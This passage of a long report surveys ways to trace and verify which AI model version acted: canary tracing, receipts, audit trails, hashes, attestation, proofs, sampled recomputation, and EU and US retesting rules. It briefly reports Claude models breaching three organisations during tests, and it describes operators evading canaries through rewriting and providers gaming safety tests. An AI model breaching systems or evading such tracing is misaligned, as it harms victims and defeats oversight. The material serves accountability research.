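Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, in events dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). The disclosure therefore came at least three months after the earliest event, though Anthropic may have traced some of the events before then.

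The models involved were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model. An outsider can look up what Anthropic published about the first two. An internal model has no public identifier, so a victim has no system card to read and no endpoint to test. Only Anthropic can say which checkpoint acted, what safeguards it had and whether a later product descends from it.

### Marking what an agent reads

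Chocron and colleagues propose a way for victims and providers to connect their records. It relies on *canaries*, signals that someone deliberately places in text the agent will read. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, acts for the victim, and the procedure has four steps:

1. The authority places canaries in a message, web page or file and notes when the agent reads it.
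2. It sends the canaries and a narrow time window to each provider that might be supplying the model.
3. Each provider searches the inputs of all sessions active in that window.
4. A provider that finds a match identifies the account, which it can warn or suspend, or name to the authority through a legal process.

If an operator is not trying to hide, a canary can be a random string such as a reference code. If the string reaches the model, it appears in the provider's log, where an ordinary text search finds it. In the tests, the search recovered every code placed in a conversation. Strings on web pages sometimes disappeared when the agent's software extracted the text, but visible ones survived at least 60% of the time, even when another language model did the extracting.

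An operator trying to avoid detection can paraphrase everything before it reaches the provider, which destroys exact strings. For such cases, the researchers use *semantic canaries*, which are properties of the content such as a caller's mood, the topic or the layout of a page. Because a single property is too common to identify anyone, the authority draws a secret set of *k* properties from a larger list, and a session counts as a match if a classifier finds at least *m* of them.

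With five properties per set, a match required three of them in conversations and four in the other settings:

| Setting | Marked sessions found | After paraphrasing | After targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

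In the targeted attack, the operator knows the full list of properties and rewrites each one it finds, but does not know which five the authority chose. This attack defeated the method about four times out of five in conversations. It worked less often on web pages because they repeat their purpose in headings, menus and text, so some of the evidence survives.

False matches are a serious problem because a large provider runs many sessions at once. If 100,000 conversations were active in the search window, a search with a false-match rate of 1.5% would return about 1,500 unrelated ones alongside the right one. Requiring six of the nine properties to match lowers the rate to 0.20%, or about 200 conversations, but finds the right one only 79% of the time. Repeating the procedure would help if the agent kept using one account. If errors were independent, two rounds at this stricter setting would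 leave an average of 0.4 unrelated matches (100,000 × 0.002²) and find the right account 62% of the time (0.79²). Real errors are probably not independent, since a customer who sounds angry in one exchange may well sound angry in the next.

Chocron and colleagues describe the output as a ranked list for people to review. That use is reasonable, but suspending every matched account would punish many innocent customers. A random string is much safer evidence because an unrelated session is very unlikely to contain it.

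Evasion also damages or loses data. When the researchers used nine properties per conversation, targeted rewriting made messages more than twice as long and removed over a quarter of the names and numbers. The authority still found 84.7% of the marked conversations. An operator could instead discard every conversation that contains enough properties from the list, but at the stricter setting this would lose 84% of ordinary conversations. The researchers did not measure the damage from rewriting at five properties, where rewriting worked best.

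The tests used synthetic conversations, stored web pages and hacking exercises built for the study. The hacking agent ran on a model with 9 billion weights, and the study had only 150 unmarked hacking sessions for measuring false matches. Marked web pages and hacking sessions were also longer than unmarked ones, which gave the classifier more text and may have inflated its success.

The method needs an agent that is still active, and the authority must be able to influence what it reads next. It might also work after the event if the agent read a long piece of text that no other session contained in that window, because that text can serve as a canary. A company could therefore submit an unusual file name from its own server, provided the log still exists. The method cannot trace an operator who runs the model on its own machines.

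The provider must also be honest, but in the Hugging Face case the search would have identified the same company that held the logs. The log that the protocol assumes records each call's input, output, time, session and account, but not which system was served. An investigator can therefore find the right customer without learning which version was involved.

### A receipt for each answer

Schmalbach proposes to fill this gap with a *route receipt*, a short record of how the service handled one request. The required fields are:

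- the version of the receipt format, a receipt number, a request number and the time
- whether the model identifier was fixed or could move
- whether a fallback occurred, meaning that the service used a different route from the one planned
- whether a safety measure intervened
- the type of region that processed the request
- whether the answer was complete
- which details the provider has withheld

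Optional fields record the model requested and the model that answered, the service tier, the reasoning effort, the tools used, any shortening of the input, and the companies that handled the request.

Schmalbach imagines a company that summarises contracts. One summary leaves out an important exception. The receipt shows that the alias `contract-pro-latest` pointed to a version dated April 18, but the company had tested one dated March 2. It also shows that no fallback occurred and lists the passages the model received. The engineers can then rerun the request on the March version with the same passages to see whether the update caused the error.

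The receipt helps here only because it includes the name of the model that answered, and that field is optional. None of the listed fields identifies the system prompt, the version of the safety filter or the numerical precision. To be useful for safety investigations, a receipt would need a mandatory field that identifies the whole configuration.

Some services already return parts of such a record. OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon report the service tier that handled a request, and OpenRouter returns the model it used after a fallback. Schmalbach surveyed eight platforms' documentation in April 2026 and found none that offered a complete receipt a customer could keep with the answer. The survey did not measure how often routes change, and Schmalbach's main example is fictional, so the benefit of receipts remains untested.

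### A record of changes and approvals

A receipt can show that version B answered, but not why the company replaced version A. Ojewale and colleagues propose *audit trails*, which record technical changes and the decisions behind them. A trail starts with the choice of a base model and the terms of its licence. It then records the data used for fine-tuning, each version of the prompts, tools and safety rules, the evaluations and their scope, and each release. It also records approvals and exceptions, with the name of the person or team responsible.

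The entries must be *tamper-evident*, so that nobody can quietly rewrite them after an accident. One common technique links entries by hashes. If *e<sub>t</sub>* is the new entry and *h<sub>t−1</sub>* is the previous hash, the software calculates

*h<sub>t</sub>* = *H*(*h<sub>t−1</sub>* ‖ *e<sub>t</sub>*),

where *H* is the hash function and ‖ joins the two pieces. Changing an old entry changes every hash after it. A company that controls the whole log could still recalculate them all, so someone outside should regularly receive a copy of the latest hash. The technique cannot detect an entry that was false when the company wrote it, or an event that the company never recorded.

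Missing information can go unnoticed even in an elaborate system. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) describes a release process for AI software that ran automatic evaluations and could block a release. In all fourteen evidence records for one build, the field meant to identify the tested system was empty. The only remaining identifier named a server slot and was the same for two different releases. An outside tool found the problem after the process's own checks had missed it, and the engineers fixed it within a week.

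Trails also have to cross company boundaries. In a second invented case from Ojewale and colleagues, a vendor fine-tunes a model that drafts notes for a health system's doctors, and patients later miss follow-up care. The vendor knows how it trained the model, and the health system knows which doctors had access and how often they accepted a draft with few changes. An investigator could connect a vendor's update with a change in the notes the next day only if the two organizations' records shared identifiers.

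### Agent platforms and their version numbers

Many companies build agents on platforms that could keep such records. In August 2026, Azarang surveyed the documentation of 47 platforms, 20 that build and release software and 27 that serve models or agents. Among other things, Azarang checked whether each platform records an agent's complete configuration by default, including the model version, instructions, tool definitions, retrieval and runtime settings.

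By default, 16 of the 27 model and agent platforms save most or all of the configuration as a named or numbered version that customers cannot change. None of the 47 produces a content hash of the complete configuration by default, and two offer a hash of part of it as an option.

A fixed version number may not be enough to show which model or files produced an action. Vercel's deployments do not change once created, but a customer's team can set routing rules that send its requests to a different model without a new deployment. An investigator would then find the same deployment number before and after the switch. Google's Vertex AI saves the addresses of some files instead of their contents, so someone could replace a file without changing the version number. Dify lets customers delete old versions.

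The two largest model vendors are taking opposite approaches to version records. Anthropic has introduced numbered versions that cover an agent's model, instructions, tools and skills. OpenAI plans to shut down its stored prompts and its agent builder on November 30, 2026, which will leave customers to keep these records in their own code repositories. Careful customers may prefer this, but an investigator will find no records if the customer has not kept them.

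The survey's only author, Azarang, used AI tools to grade the documents twice, the second time without access to the first grades. The grades for named versions matched on 21 of the 27 platforms. Azarang treats the count of 16 as an upper limit, because vendors may promise more in their documents than their systems record. The absence of complete hashes is better supported, since the second round also found none on any platform.

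### The origin of a much-quoted figure

Azarang supports the case against relying on names with the claim that 40.87% of changes to model weights on the largest model registry appeared in neither the model's name nor its documentation. The figure comes from *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2024). The paper's abstract describes the figure in almost the same way, but its results show that the figure measures something else.

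Ajibode and colleagues counted 1,282,874 file changes in the repositories of 52,227 language models. Of these, 524,419 (40.88%) affected files that contain weights. This percentage does not measure how many weight changes went unrecorded.

The paper also gives a figure closer to that share. Only 3,471 of the models had a version number in their name. The researchers compare this with the 524,419 weight changes and conclude that names reflected just 0.66% of them, which would leave more than 99% unmarked. The comparison is rough because it sets a number of models against a number of changes. The count also treats every new weight file as a possible new version, even if a developer only saved the same weights in another format.

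Hugging Face records each change under a hash, as Git does, so someone who noted the hash can retrieve the exact files. The original study therefore supports the conclusion that names are a poor record of changes to weights, but the 40.87% figure is not a reliable measure of how poor they are.

### What a content hash identifies

Receipts, audit trails and version numbers are statements by the company that runs the system. To prove a link between a test and an answer, the evaluator and the service must first use the same identifier for the same configuration. A content hash can serve as that identifier.

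A hash of the weights says nothing about the system prompt or the safety filter. A provider could hash each component and then combine the results:

*h* = *H*(*h*<sub>weights</sub> ‖ *h*<sub>prompt</sub> ‖ *h*<sub>filter</sub> ‖ *h*<sub>settings</sub>).

The provider could publish *h* without revealing any component, and later show one component to an auditor, who could check it against *h*. The provider would need to add a secret random string to a short prompt before hashing it, since an outsider could otherwise guess the text and test each guess.

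Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, comes close to this. According to Azarang, its hash covers the weights, prompt template, system prompt and model parameters, but not the serving configuration.

A single hash can be too strict, because a tested system and its production copy usually differ in harmless ways, such as the server environment's label. Azarang solves this by declaring in advance which components must match. These include instructions, model names, software libraries and safety rules, but not the environment label. Without such a list, a check would either raise an alarm at every release or compare nothing useful.

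Replicate already identifies its deployed versions by content hash and keeps the old ones available. A customer who sends a request sees the hash that Replicate reports but cannot inspect the memory of the machine that answers, so the customer has to trust Replicate to run the version it names. The hash does specify exactly which version Replicate claims to run, and it would expose an honest mix-up. But Abraham and Bucknall go slightly too far when they conclude that an evaluator who records the hash can later verify that the service is running an identical copy.

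At one gigabyte per second, software can hash a 140-gigabyte file in less than two and a half minutes, and it needs to do so only once per version.

### Hardware that signs answers

*Attestation* can reduce the need to trust the host. It uses a chip in which the manufacturer has placed a secret signing key. When the machine starts, the chip hashes the software being loaded and signs a statement containing that hash. The software then creates its own key for signing answers, and the chip's statement certifies that key.

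A customer checks that the manufacturer's certificate shows the chip is genuine, that the software's hash matches the hash of software an auditor has examined, and that the answer's signature is valid. If the audited software also hashes the weights, prompt and settings before using them, the signature can cover those too. An evaluator who recorded the same values during a safety test would then have a checkable link from the test to a single answer.

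The customer no longer has to rely on the host's word alone, but now has to trust the manufacturer, the auditor and the physical security of the chip. The auditor's work is essential because a hash shows only that the same program is running, and an unexamined program might load any weights.

The proof covers only what runs on the protected machine. A safety filter often runs on a separate server, and a retrieved web page may change from one minute to the next. A router may also send the request to an unprotected machine, which the customer can detect only if she requires a signature for every answer and rejects those without one.

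The chip must encrypt data that leaves it, which slows communication between the main processor and the graphics chips. Calculations still run at about normal speed, so a large model that computes for a long time on little data slows down proportionally less than a small one. Hosts also need suitable hardware, and must publish a new hash and obtain a new audit whenever they update the serving software. A company that updates its software every week could spend more on repeated audits than it loses to the slowdown.

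Ristea and Mavroudis regard attestation as complementary to behavioural fingerprints, which need no cooperation from the provider but give only statistical evidence.

A signature is useful only if people can find what it refers to. Azarang examined 15 public software projects known to use signing tools. Seven published only source code on their release pages, so there was no finished program there to compare with a signature. The finished programs may have been on sites the study did not examine. Another seven projects could be checked, and five of those had a complete link from file to signature. AI providers could create the same problem if they signed answers but published the hashes of the tested versions somewhere customers never look, or not at all.

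### Proofs without revealing the weights

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets one party show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A provider would first publish a *commitment* to its model's weights, a value that ties the provider to those weights without disclosing them. With each answer, it would supply a proof that the committed weights produce that answer from the customer's input. The customer's software would check the proof, which is far quicker than running the model.

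The customer relies on the mathematics, the software that implements it, and an evaluator who confirms that the tested model had the same commitment. She does not have to trust a chip manufacturer or the host. The commitment alone does not show that the model is safe, since a provider can commit to a dangerous model just as easily.

The drawback is that proving a model's calculations are correct takes many times more computation than doing them. A model with 70 billion weights performs roughly 70 billion multiplications for each token, or 35 trillion for a 500-token answer, and the provider has to prove that all of them are correct. Proofs are therefore more realistic for small models, or for a few disputed answers, than for every message in a busy chatbot.

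Precision is also a problem, because these proof systems work with whole numbers, whereas language models normally use rounded decimals. The provider has to convert the model first, a step that resembles quantisation. The converted model may respond differently from the original to borderline requests, so the evaluator would have to test the converted model, which is the one the proof covers.

A proof covers only the calculations the provider includes. If it covers the model but not the filter, a provider can weaken the filter and still produce valid proofs. The random choice of tokens needs its own proof, or the provider could generate several answers and send the one it prefers.

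### Recomputing a sample of answers

An auditor who has the weights can repeat some of the work. The host records each request, its answer, the settings and the random seed. The auditor later picks answers at random and runs the same inputs through a trusted copy of the model. If the host used the declared system, the recorded tokens should match those the trusted copy chooses, apart from occasional rounding differences.

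Checking an answer takes less computing time than writing it. The model needs a separate pass for each token it writes, but an auditor who has the full answer can obtain the scores for every position in one pass. Recomputing 1% of answers therefore adds less than 1% to computing costs, not counting storage and staff.

A small sample can detect substitution if the host cannot predict which answers the auditor will check. The calculation is the same as for IRIS, but assumes that the auditor recognises every substituted answer. If a host uses another model for 10% of requests, 29 checks leave about a 5% chance of missing the substitution. If the share is 1%, the auditor needs about 300 checks to reach the same chance. The assumption is realistic for a different model but less so for a copy with slightly lower precision.

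The host should send the auditor a hash of its complete log before the auditor draws the sample. Otherwise the host could see which answers were selected and rewrite those entries. The log must also match what customers received, and customers can check this if they keep their own copies.

Anyone with enough hardware can audit an open-weight model, but the developer of a closed model has to give the auditor access to the weights, perhaps on a secured computer in the developer's building. The auditor must also have the system prompt, retrieved documents and filter, or the check will cover only the model. Checking a random sample of requests will probably miss a change that affects one request in a million, and those may be the most dangerous requests. After an incident, however, the auditor can recompute the disputed answer.

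### Privacy, secrecy, security and cost

Detailed logs put users' privacy at risk. Prompts can contain medical worries, legal problems and business plans, which employees might misuse or hackers might steal. Some laws require certain logs, but privacy is a good reason to delete text quickly. Quick deletion can also destroy the evidence needed to trace an action. In the Medicare case, a provider that kept prompts for 30 days would have deleted those of June 18 by July 18, before OpenAI learned of the event.

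Providers could keep the text for a short time and a receipt identifying the served system for much longer, since the receipt does not need to contain the question. They could also store a hash of each answer, so that a customer who had kept a copy could later show that it was genuine. Schmalbach warns that receipts can contain sensitive information about users and operations, so access to them needs limits too. This solution doesn't help a victim who has only traces of an agent's actions, because searching for canaries requires the agent's inputs. The case for keeping the full text longer is stronger for high-risk agents.

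Searching logs for canaries could also let a government identify a journalist or dissident whose agent reads a marked page. Chocron and colleagues propose accepting requests only from authorised bodies, recording them for later review, and keeping the search inside the provider so that unrelated conversations stay private. These safeguards would protect people poorly in a country where those who grant the authority are themselves a threat.

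Companies may object that records reveal trade secrets, such as how a router weighs cost against quality. Schmalbach replies that a provider can give the result on a receipt without the reasoning. The provider could write "capacity fallback" without naming the supplier that failed, but must disclose when it has withheld a detail. Customers would see only simple labels, developers more, and auditors the fullest version. Hashes protect secrets further, since they let an outsider notice that a component has changed without learning what it contains.

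The security objection is stronger for filters than for model versions. An attacker who learns which rule blocked a request can rephrase the request and try again. Attackers could learn from a hash alone that the provider had updated its filter, and start testing for new weaknesses that day. But they can already detect many changes by sending requests, while victims and auditors have few other ways to find out. A provider could give auditors the filter's hash immediately and publish it after a delay.

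The cost depends on how much a provider wants to prove. If a service handled a billion requests a day and stored a 32-byte configuration hash with each, the hashes would take up 32 gigabytes a day, less space than one compressed copy of a large model. Designing the system, controlling access and answering customers' questions would cost more than the storage. Signed answers need particular hardware, and zero-knowledge proofs need much more computation, so it would make little sense to require either for every routine request, such as one for a recipe or a joke.

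More records can also give a false sense of control. A company could issue millions of receipts and still choose bad routes or ignore what the receipts show, which Schmalbach calls compliance theatre. A record is useful if someone can use it to answer a specific question, such as whether the system that gave this mortgage advice was the one the bank had approved. The bank could check that with little effort using a stored hash of the full configuration, provided it trusts its supplier. If the supplier has a reason to lie, the bank needs a signature from trusted hardware or an auditor who can repeat the calculation.

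## When a changed model must be tested or reported again

Whether a company must repeat its safety tests after changing a model depends on the law and on what developers have promised, so even a complete record of every version would not settle the question. Some rules are based on the effect of a change, others on the computing power it took, and several on whether the model has become more capable.

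### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on *high-risk* systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or works as part of a medical device. The *provider* of such a system is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. A company that builds a hiring tool on an OpenAI model is therefore the provider of that tool. Before selling it, the company must show in a *conformity assessment* that the tool meets the Act's requirements, including those on risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy.

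The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, defines a *substantial modification* as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose. A system modified in this way needs a new conformity assessment, even if it stays with its current user, under the text in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*.

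The definition does not specify how strongly a change must affect compliance. Under the European Commission's *Recital 128*, one of the explanatory notes that precede the Act's articles, a change that "may affect" compliance is enough, such as a new operating system or software architecture. On that reading, even new serving software could require a new assessment.

In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) finds a more practical test in the Commission's guide to its older product rules. Under that guide, a change is substantial if the original risk assessment did not cover it, it creates a new hazard or increases the risk, and it requires new protective measures. Software updates count as maintenance if they do not affect compliance. After a substantial change, the company need not repeat tests on aspects the change did not affect, so the new assessment can cost much less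 than the first.

Schnurr's paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. It uses the example of a retailer that ranks job applicants with a high-risk tool. In one variant, the personnel department uses settings the vendor provides to adjust the scoring weights and lower the shortlist cut-off. Different people may reach the shortlist, although no code or training data has changed. In another, the vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the tool with a newer version, which significantly changes the tool's accuracy.

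Schnurr leaves both variants open because the answer depends on what the first assessment anticipated. A vendor can avoid later work by defining that assessment broadly. This rewards vendors for planning ahead but also gives them a reason to describe their plans so loosely that almost any later model fits.

An update to one system can also change how another behaves. In Schnurr's second case, a hospital uses one program to estimate how risky an operation is for each patient, and another to raise an alarm if the patient gets worse afterwards. The second program sets its alarm threshold according to the risk class the first one assigns. If the first program's vendor recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, the update is probably not a substantial modification. But the alarms may become less reliable, even though nobody has changed the alarm program.

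Under the Act, any of the changes discussed so far, including a new system prompt, a new filter, a router change or a quantised copy, can be a substantial modification of a high-risk system if the provider did not plan for it and it affects, for example, accuracy or robustness. The same changes to an ordinary chatbot cannot count, because a substantial modification is defined relative to an earlier conformity assessment, and a chatbot without a high-risk purpose never had one.

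In June 2026, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on where to draw the line. Schnurr suggests that the guidelines list typical changes, including reconfigured filters and revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities, with examples on both sides of the line. Draft guidance for another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, already does this for software updates. Its criteria are whether an update enables new kinds of attack and whether it changes the likelihood or impact of known risks. The same method would work for a safety filter, since a provider can measure whether a new filter lets through more known harmful requests.

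### Who must act, and from when

If another company substantially modifies a high-risk system, it becomes the system's provider and takes over the provider's duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, specifies that the original provider must then give the new one adequate technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one.

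A company that supplies a model for someone else's high-risk system must also agree in writing what information and technical access it will give. The Omnibus makes a breach of either duty punishable by a fine. It does not list notice of updates among the agreement's required terms, so the buyer has to ask for it. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, point out that the vendor of a hiring tool is responsible for its final compliance even when the model's developer holds the necessary facts.

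The Omnibus also postponed the main high-risk duties. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit checks, and from August 2, 2028 to products under other EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

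This exemption covers a whole "type and model", so a company that lawfully sold one unit before the deadline can keep selling identical units after it. This rule suits machines better than hosted services. A hiring tool released in November 2027 might run on different weights every month, and the Omnibus does not specify whether new weights or a new prompt change its "design". A provider therefore has an incentive to keep the old name and treat each change as insignificant.

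The same dates apply to the duty to keep logs. A high-risk system must record events automatically, and its provider and deployer must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The logs have to help identify situations that could lead to a substantial modification, but the Act does not expressly require each log entry to include the version that produced an answer. Version numbers and a history of changes belong in the technical documentation. An investigator may therefore have to match the time of an event with the dates in that history. This does not work when two versions are running at once, as in a gradual rollout or when a router divides requests between them.

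### General-purpose models

According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2, 2026. Developers must maintain technical documentation, but the Act exempts free and open-source models from this duty unless they carry *systemic risk*. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them and reduce the risks.

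The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 count everything a developer does to a model after its main training run starts as part of the same model's lifecycle. A developer that trains its model further has therefore not created a new one, but it must keep any required documentation current and, if the model carries systemic risk, continue to assess the risks.

For a company that modifies somebody else's model, the guidelines use a threshold of computing power. The company becomes the provider of the modified model if

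*C*<sub>modification</sub> > *C*<sub>original</sub> / 3,

where *C* is the number of operations used in training. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight and token. A model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text would need about 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which puts the threshold at 2.1 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Running 260,000 tokens of calibration text through the model to prepare a 4-bit copy takes two operations per weight and token, or about 3.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> in total. That is more than 50 million times too little.

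A new prompt, filter or routing rule involves no training, so it cannot reach the Commission's threshold either. Abraham and Bucknall note that the threshold mainly concerns fine-tuning and leaves many changes to the system around the model unaddressed. Even for fine-tuning, it is a poor guide to safety, since training on ten harmful examples undid most of Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusals in one of the experiments described earlier. Its advantage is that a company can calculate in advance whether a change will cross it.

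Developers who sign the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary 2025 Code of Practice write a *model report* for the Commission's AI Office, explaining why they consider a model's systemic risks acceptable. They must update the report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation. The Code's examples include further training, access to new tools, more computing power per answer, and a material change in how people use the model. If developers make such a change deliberately, they must finish a new risk assessment and the updated report before releasing it.

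Whether a new filter requires an update depends on the developer's original argument for release. Suppose the developer justified the release by showing that its classifier blocks nearly all requests for help with biological weapons. A weaker classifier would undermine that argument even if the model's weights stayed the same. A new instruction to write shorter answers probably would not. A router that sends dangerous questions to a less protected model should also require an update, but the developer initially decides whether the change is material.

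The Code also says developers must send an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as a model whose capabilities and behaviour have not changed. This should catch a series of small updates that nobody considered material individually. Under the Code's transparency chapter, developers keep earlier versions of a model's documentation until ten years after the model's release. The AI Office can ask for these documents, but customers and victims generally cannot.

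### American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including later fine-tuning. They must publish a transparency report before or when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report.

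The law does not define "substantially modified". Instead, it requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is large enough to report. The criteria can therefore change as the technology does, and outsiders can hold a company to the criteria it published. But two developers could make the same change and have different duties, and a company that writes narrow criteria will have less to report. The statute does not specify whether a change to a prompt, filter, router or precision counts.

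New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Lawmakers amended it in 2026 to follow California's law closely, and its requirements for changed models also depend on whether the change is a substantial modification.

Illinois's SB 315 concerns annual audits. An annual audit is due whether or not anyone decides that a model has changed enough to need one, so it avoids the problem of defining a modification. However, a change made the week after an audit could go unexamined for almost a year. An auditor who looks only at the version in service on the day of the visit would also miss any versions introduced and withdrawn since the last audit. A list of every configuration served in that period would let the auditor choose which ones to examine.

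### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more exact procedure for medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make the planned changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

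The plan has three parts. The first describes each intended change. The second sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they affect one another. Suppose a company sells software that detects collapsed lungs on X-rays. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new hospitals, provided that the new version finds at least 92% of cases in a fixed test set and does no worse than the old one for any age group. The company could not release a version under the plan if it found 94% of cases overall but did worse than the old one for children.

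The AI Act's exemption for planned changes resembles this arrangement. It covers changes "pre-determined by the provider" in systems that continue to learn after release. But in most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so no outsider approves the plan or the pass mark beforehand. The FDA's version protects better against vague plans but requires more work from both the agency and the manufacturer.

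The procedure suits changes that a company can foresee and control. A manufacturer that builds a device on a hosted language model can promise to test every update only if the host announces updates and keeps the old version available during the tests. If the device uses an alias, the new model might be answering doctors' questions before the test begins. General-purpose models also lack a narrow intended use, so a developer would have to choose test sets and pass marks for thousands of tasks. A plan limited to refusals and a few dangerous abilities would be easier to write.

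### Triggers in developers' own frameworks

Large developers have also published rules for when they will evaluate a model again. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covered every new frontier model the company planned to release. It covered incremental updates and distilled models only if their capabilities had risen unexpectedly and significantly. It also covered significant changes in how OpenAI offered an existing model, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it, if the change meant the earlier reports on capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably applied.

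The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework called for a risk assessment when a model was first released externally. Later versions of the model needed another assessment if they had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better.

Anthropic's policy of May 2025 called for a comprehensive assessment if a model had four times the effective computing power of the last one assessed, or if six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods had accumulated. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, instead relies on Risk Reports that Anthropic publishes every three to six months.

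Most of these triggers apply when a model becomes more capable, which makes sense for dangers such as help with biological weapons, where greater ability could do more harm. But a model can also become more dangerous by refusing less while its abilities stay the same or decline, as some of the quantised copies did. OpenAI's clause on safeguards could cover such a change, because a report on how well the safeguards work would no longer apply. A trigger based on better performance would not cover it, and would probably not have covered the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, since the problem was the model's manner and not a new ability.

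### Three triggers for hosted models

Abraham and Bucknall propose to replace terms such as "material change" with three triggers, each with its own duty:

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large enough shift on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in refusals on a fixed safety test, or a dangerous ability the system did not have before | Evaluate the system again in full and possibly reconsider its legal status |
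| Drift | A large enough change in the behavioural fingerprint over many prompts | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, classifiers, retrieval, routing, tools, computing budget per answer, or tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens) | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

The component trigger is the easiest to apply because it requires no measurement. A company knows when it has edited a prompt or replaced a filter, even if the effect is tiny. But if a provider changes its routing many times a day, one important entry could be lost among thousands of trivial ones, so the log would need a way to mark changes that affect safety.

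The other two triggers require tests after each change, and someone has to decide how large a shift should count. Abraham and Bucknall call their numerical thresholds illustrative and leave open where to set them. A low threshold would produce false alarms from random variation, while a high one would let a developer make several small changes in a row without crossing it. Comparing each version with the last fully evaluated one, not just with the version before it, would keep such changes from adding up unnoticed.

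Companies may also tune their models to the trigger tests. If a developer knows the 500 harmful requests in the safety test, it can train the new version to refuse those and pay less attention to other requests. The score would stay the same while behaviour outside the test got worse. Abraham and Bucknall accept this objection. They suggest changing the tests regularly or giving qualified outsiders a secret set, which they concede would reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

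Scores from different sets of tests are not comparable, so a tester who changes the tests would have to run both the old and new versions of the model on each new set. This is possible only while the provider keeps the old version running. Secret tests also become less secret with every use, because the provider sees each request that reaches its servers. The component trigger is harder to game in this way, although a company could still leave a change out of its log.

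Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to resist the proposal because it would raise their costs, expose them to more audits and limit their freedom to update. They reply that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have formal rules for disclosing and re-evaluating changes, though they do not claim that AI carries the same risks.

### A host that moves from 16 bits to 4

Suppose a company hosts an open-weight model with 70 billion weights, the size used in the calculation above. To save money, it replaces the 16-bit weights with a 4-bit copy made without further training. It keeps the model's name and tells nobody. One of its customers sells a hiring tool in the EU.

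The EU's rules for general-purpose models would not require the host to do anything, because its change used far less than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. The developer has changed nothing, so any documentation it has to keep still describes the model it released. If the developer had made the same switch on its own service, and its model were powerful enough to fall under the Code's safety chapter, it would have to update its model report only if the 4-bit copy undermined the case for the model's safety, which it could not know without testing the copy.

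California's law would not apply either, because it covers companies that train frontier models, and the host has only rounded an existing model's weights. Even the model's developer would not have to publish a transparency report for it, since it was trained with far fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. New York's amended law follows the same approach. A developer's voluntary framework does not bind an independent host.

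The hiring tool's vendor, by contrast, would need a new conformity assessment from December 2027 if the 4-bit copy affected the tool's accuracy or robustness and the first assessment had not planned for lower precision. The host is more naturally seen as having changed a component it supplies, perhaps without knowing that any customer uses it for hiring, than as having modified a high-risk system and become its provider. If so, the vendor remains responsible for a change it has not heard about. Its best protection is the written agreement with its supplier, if that requires notice before any change of precision.

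A medical device built on the same endpoint would raise a similar problem in the United States. The manufacturer could use an approved change plan only if the plan covered the switch to 4 bits and the manufacturer had completed the required tests before the switch. It could not complete them in time if the host switched without warning.

Under the three-trigger proposal, a copy that refused 20 percentage points fewer harmful requests, like some of those Kadadekar tested, should set off the capability trigger and require a full evaluation. A copy whose refusal rate changed no more than the measurement noise might set off only the drift trigger, or neither. Abraham and Bucknall elsewhere count quantisation as a change to the model, but the list of components omits numerical precision, so the host would not have to disclose the switch unless somebody measured a difference. Adding precision to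 the list would fix this with little effort, because a host knows which precision it uses and Together AI already publishes it for each model. Abraham and Bucknall also leave extending their proposal to open-weight models for future work.

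## Who answers for harm when the version is uncertain

A host that switches to a 4-bit copy of a model without announcing it may not break any testing rule, but it may still have to pay damages if the copy injures someone. Liability law applies after an injury and determines which company, if any, must compensate the victim.

### Cause, duty and proof

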